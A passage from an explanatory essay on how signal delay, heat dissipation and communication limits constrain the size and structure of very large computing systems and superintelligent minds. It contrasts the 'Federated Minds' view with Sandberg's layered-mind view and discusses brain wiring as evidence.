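Two of his other designs show that the speed of a machine's parts can matter more than its size. Uranos is a swarm of machines around a star, as far out as the Earth is from the sun, and its signals take 11 minutes on average. Chronos is a ball of extremely dense matter only 100 km in radius, but its parts work so fast that it counts as far more spread out, with an *S* about 400,000 times that of Uranos.

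### Heat and total computing power

Packing processors closely reduces delays but makes them harder to cool. In a later essay, Sandberg calculates the maximum radius of a solid sphere of processors that loses heat only by radiating it from its surface and can get as hot as 3,600 kelvin, above which ordinary materials melt. The limit is 29 cm at a power density close to that of current chips and 2 km at the brain's power density. Pumping coolant through the interior allows larger machines, but the pipes take up space and lengthen the signal paths.

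Slowing the processors reduces their heat, which allows a much larger machine. For one kind of circuit in the essay, running at about 3% of full speed cuts the heat by a factor of 1,000, so the machine can be 1,000 times as wide and do about 30 million times as much computation in total, despite its slower parts. But the distance over which parts can stay synchronised grows only about 30-fold, so the machine has about 30,000 times as many separately synchronised regions. These physical limits make large, cool machines with loosely connected regions better for total computing power, and small, hot ones better for the speed of a single tightly connected train of thought.

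### Separate agents or one layered mind

The Federated Minds argument is that limits like these would force a very large intelligence to split into separate agents. A single line of computation can't keep getting faster, because atoms have a fixed size and signals can't travel faster than light. Adding lines of computation that work closely together helps for a while, but the number of pathways between them grows with the square of the number of lines. Beyond some point, the only way to keep growing is to add agents that work independently.

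These agents could start with identical knowledge and aims, and occasionally merge what they learn. If the argument is right, this would reduce performance, so the population would probably become more varied. The agents would then need a way to keep their aims compatible and to understand one another's intentions.

The step about pathways is too strong, since a system doesn't need a link between every pair of parts. Zeus has about 100 links per node, and the brain has far fewer long-range connections than it would need to link every pair of neurons. But using fewer links doesn't solve the problem of distance, so the argument can survive in a weaker form, which is that a large mind has to limit close collaboration between distant parts.

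Sandberg draws a different conclusion from the same limits. He notes that the human brain already combines fast and slow parts. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls their hand away before they feel the pain, and low-level systems similarly handle most perception and movement. Slower, higher-level systems step in when needed, and the conscious mind tends to attribute all of this activity to itself. He suggests a much larger mind could have more such levels, with fast processing inside small regions and slow coordination across the whole, and its highest level would still seem to itself to act in real time.

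Both arguments describe nearly the same hardware, with dense communication inside each region and less between regions. They differ over whether the regions remain parts of one mind. If each region of a planet-sized system thought a million times as fast as a person, it would experience the roughly 0.04 seconds a signal takes to cross the planet as 11 hours. Like a ship's captain before radio, a region would have to make many decisions before it could receive new orders. Whether it became a separate agent would depend mainly on how stable its aims were, which signal delay doesn't determine.

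The hierarchy also assumes that most thinking can stay local. People who argue that superintelligence needs dense communication reject this assumption, at least for the hardest problems. A large, otherwise fast mind would handle such problems slowly, however good its links were. So if superintelligent thought needs constant exchange among all its parts, signal delay would keep fast superintelligences small.

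### Why the brain is an uncertain guide

The brain's wiring resembles the layered arrangement, with dense connections over short distances and sparse ones over long distances. But evolution had to keep the head small and energy use low, so the sparse connections are not strong evidence for the loosely connected view. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* argues that brains probably sacrifice some computing power to save space and energy. A company that could afford more wiring might get considerably better thinking from it.

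Other biological limits make communication look harder than it is for computers. Light in fibre travels two million times as fast as a signal in a fast axon, and one fibre can carry many separate channels. Computers can also store a message until they need it, while the brain often depends on signals arriving at the right moment. Werbos and Wack point out that mammals can locate a sound from a difference of ten millionths of a second in when it reaches each ear. They also claim that intelligence fails, rather than just slowing down, when the brain's timing degrades. Even if that is true of brains, a computer can label each message with the time it was sent and wait for late ones.

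Widely scattered brains also never evolved, because an animal has to carry its brain with it. Wolfram suggests that brains produce a single stream of decisions because an animal can't move in more than one direction at once, and that this is probably why people have a single thread of conscious experience. If so, human thought may be unified more because each person has one body than because intelligence requires it. A superintelligence working on thousands of problems in different places would have much less need for a single stream of decisions.
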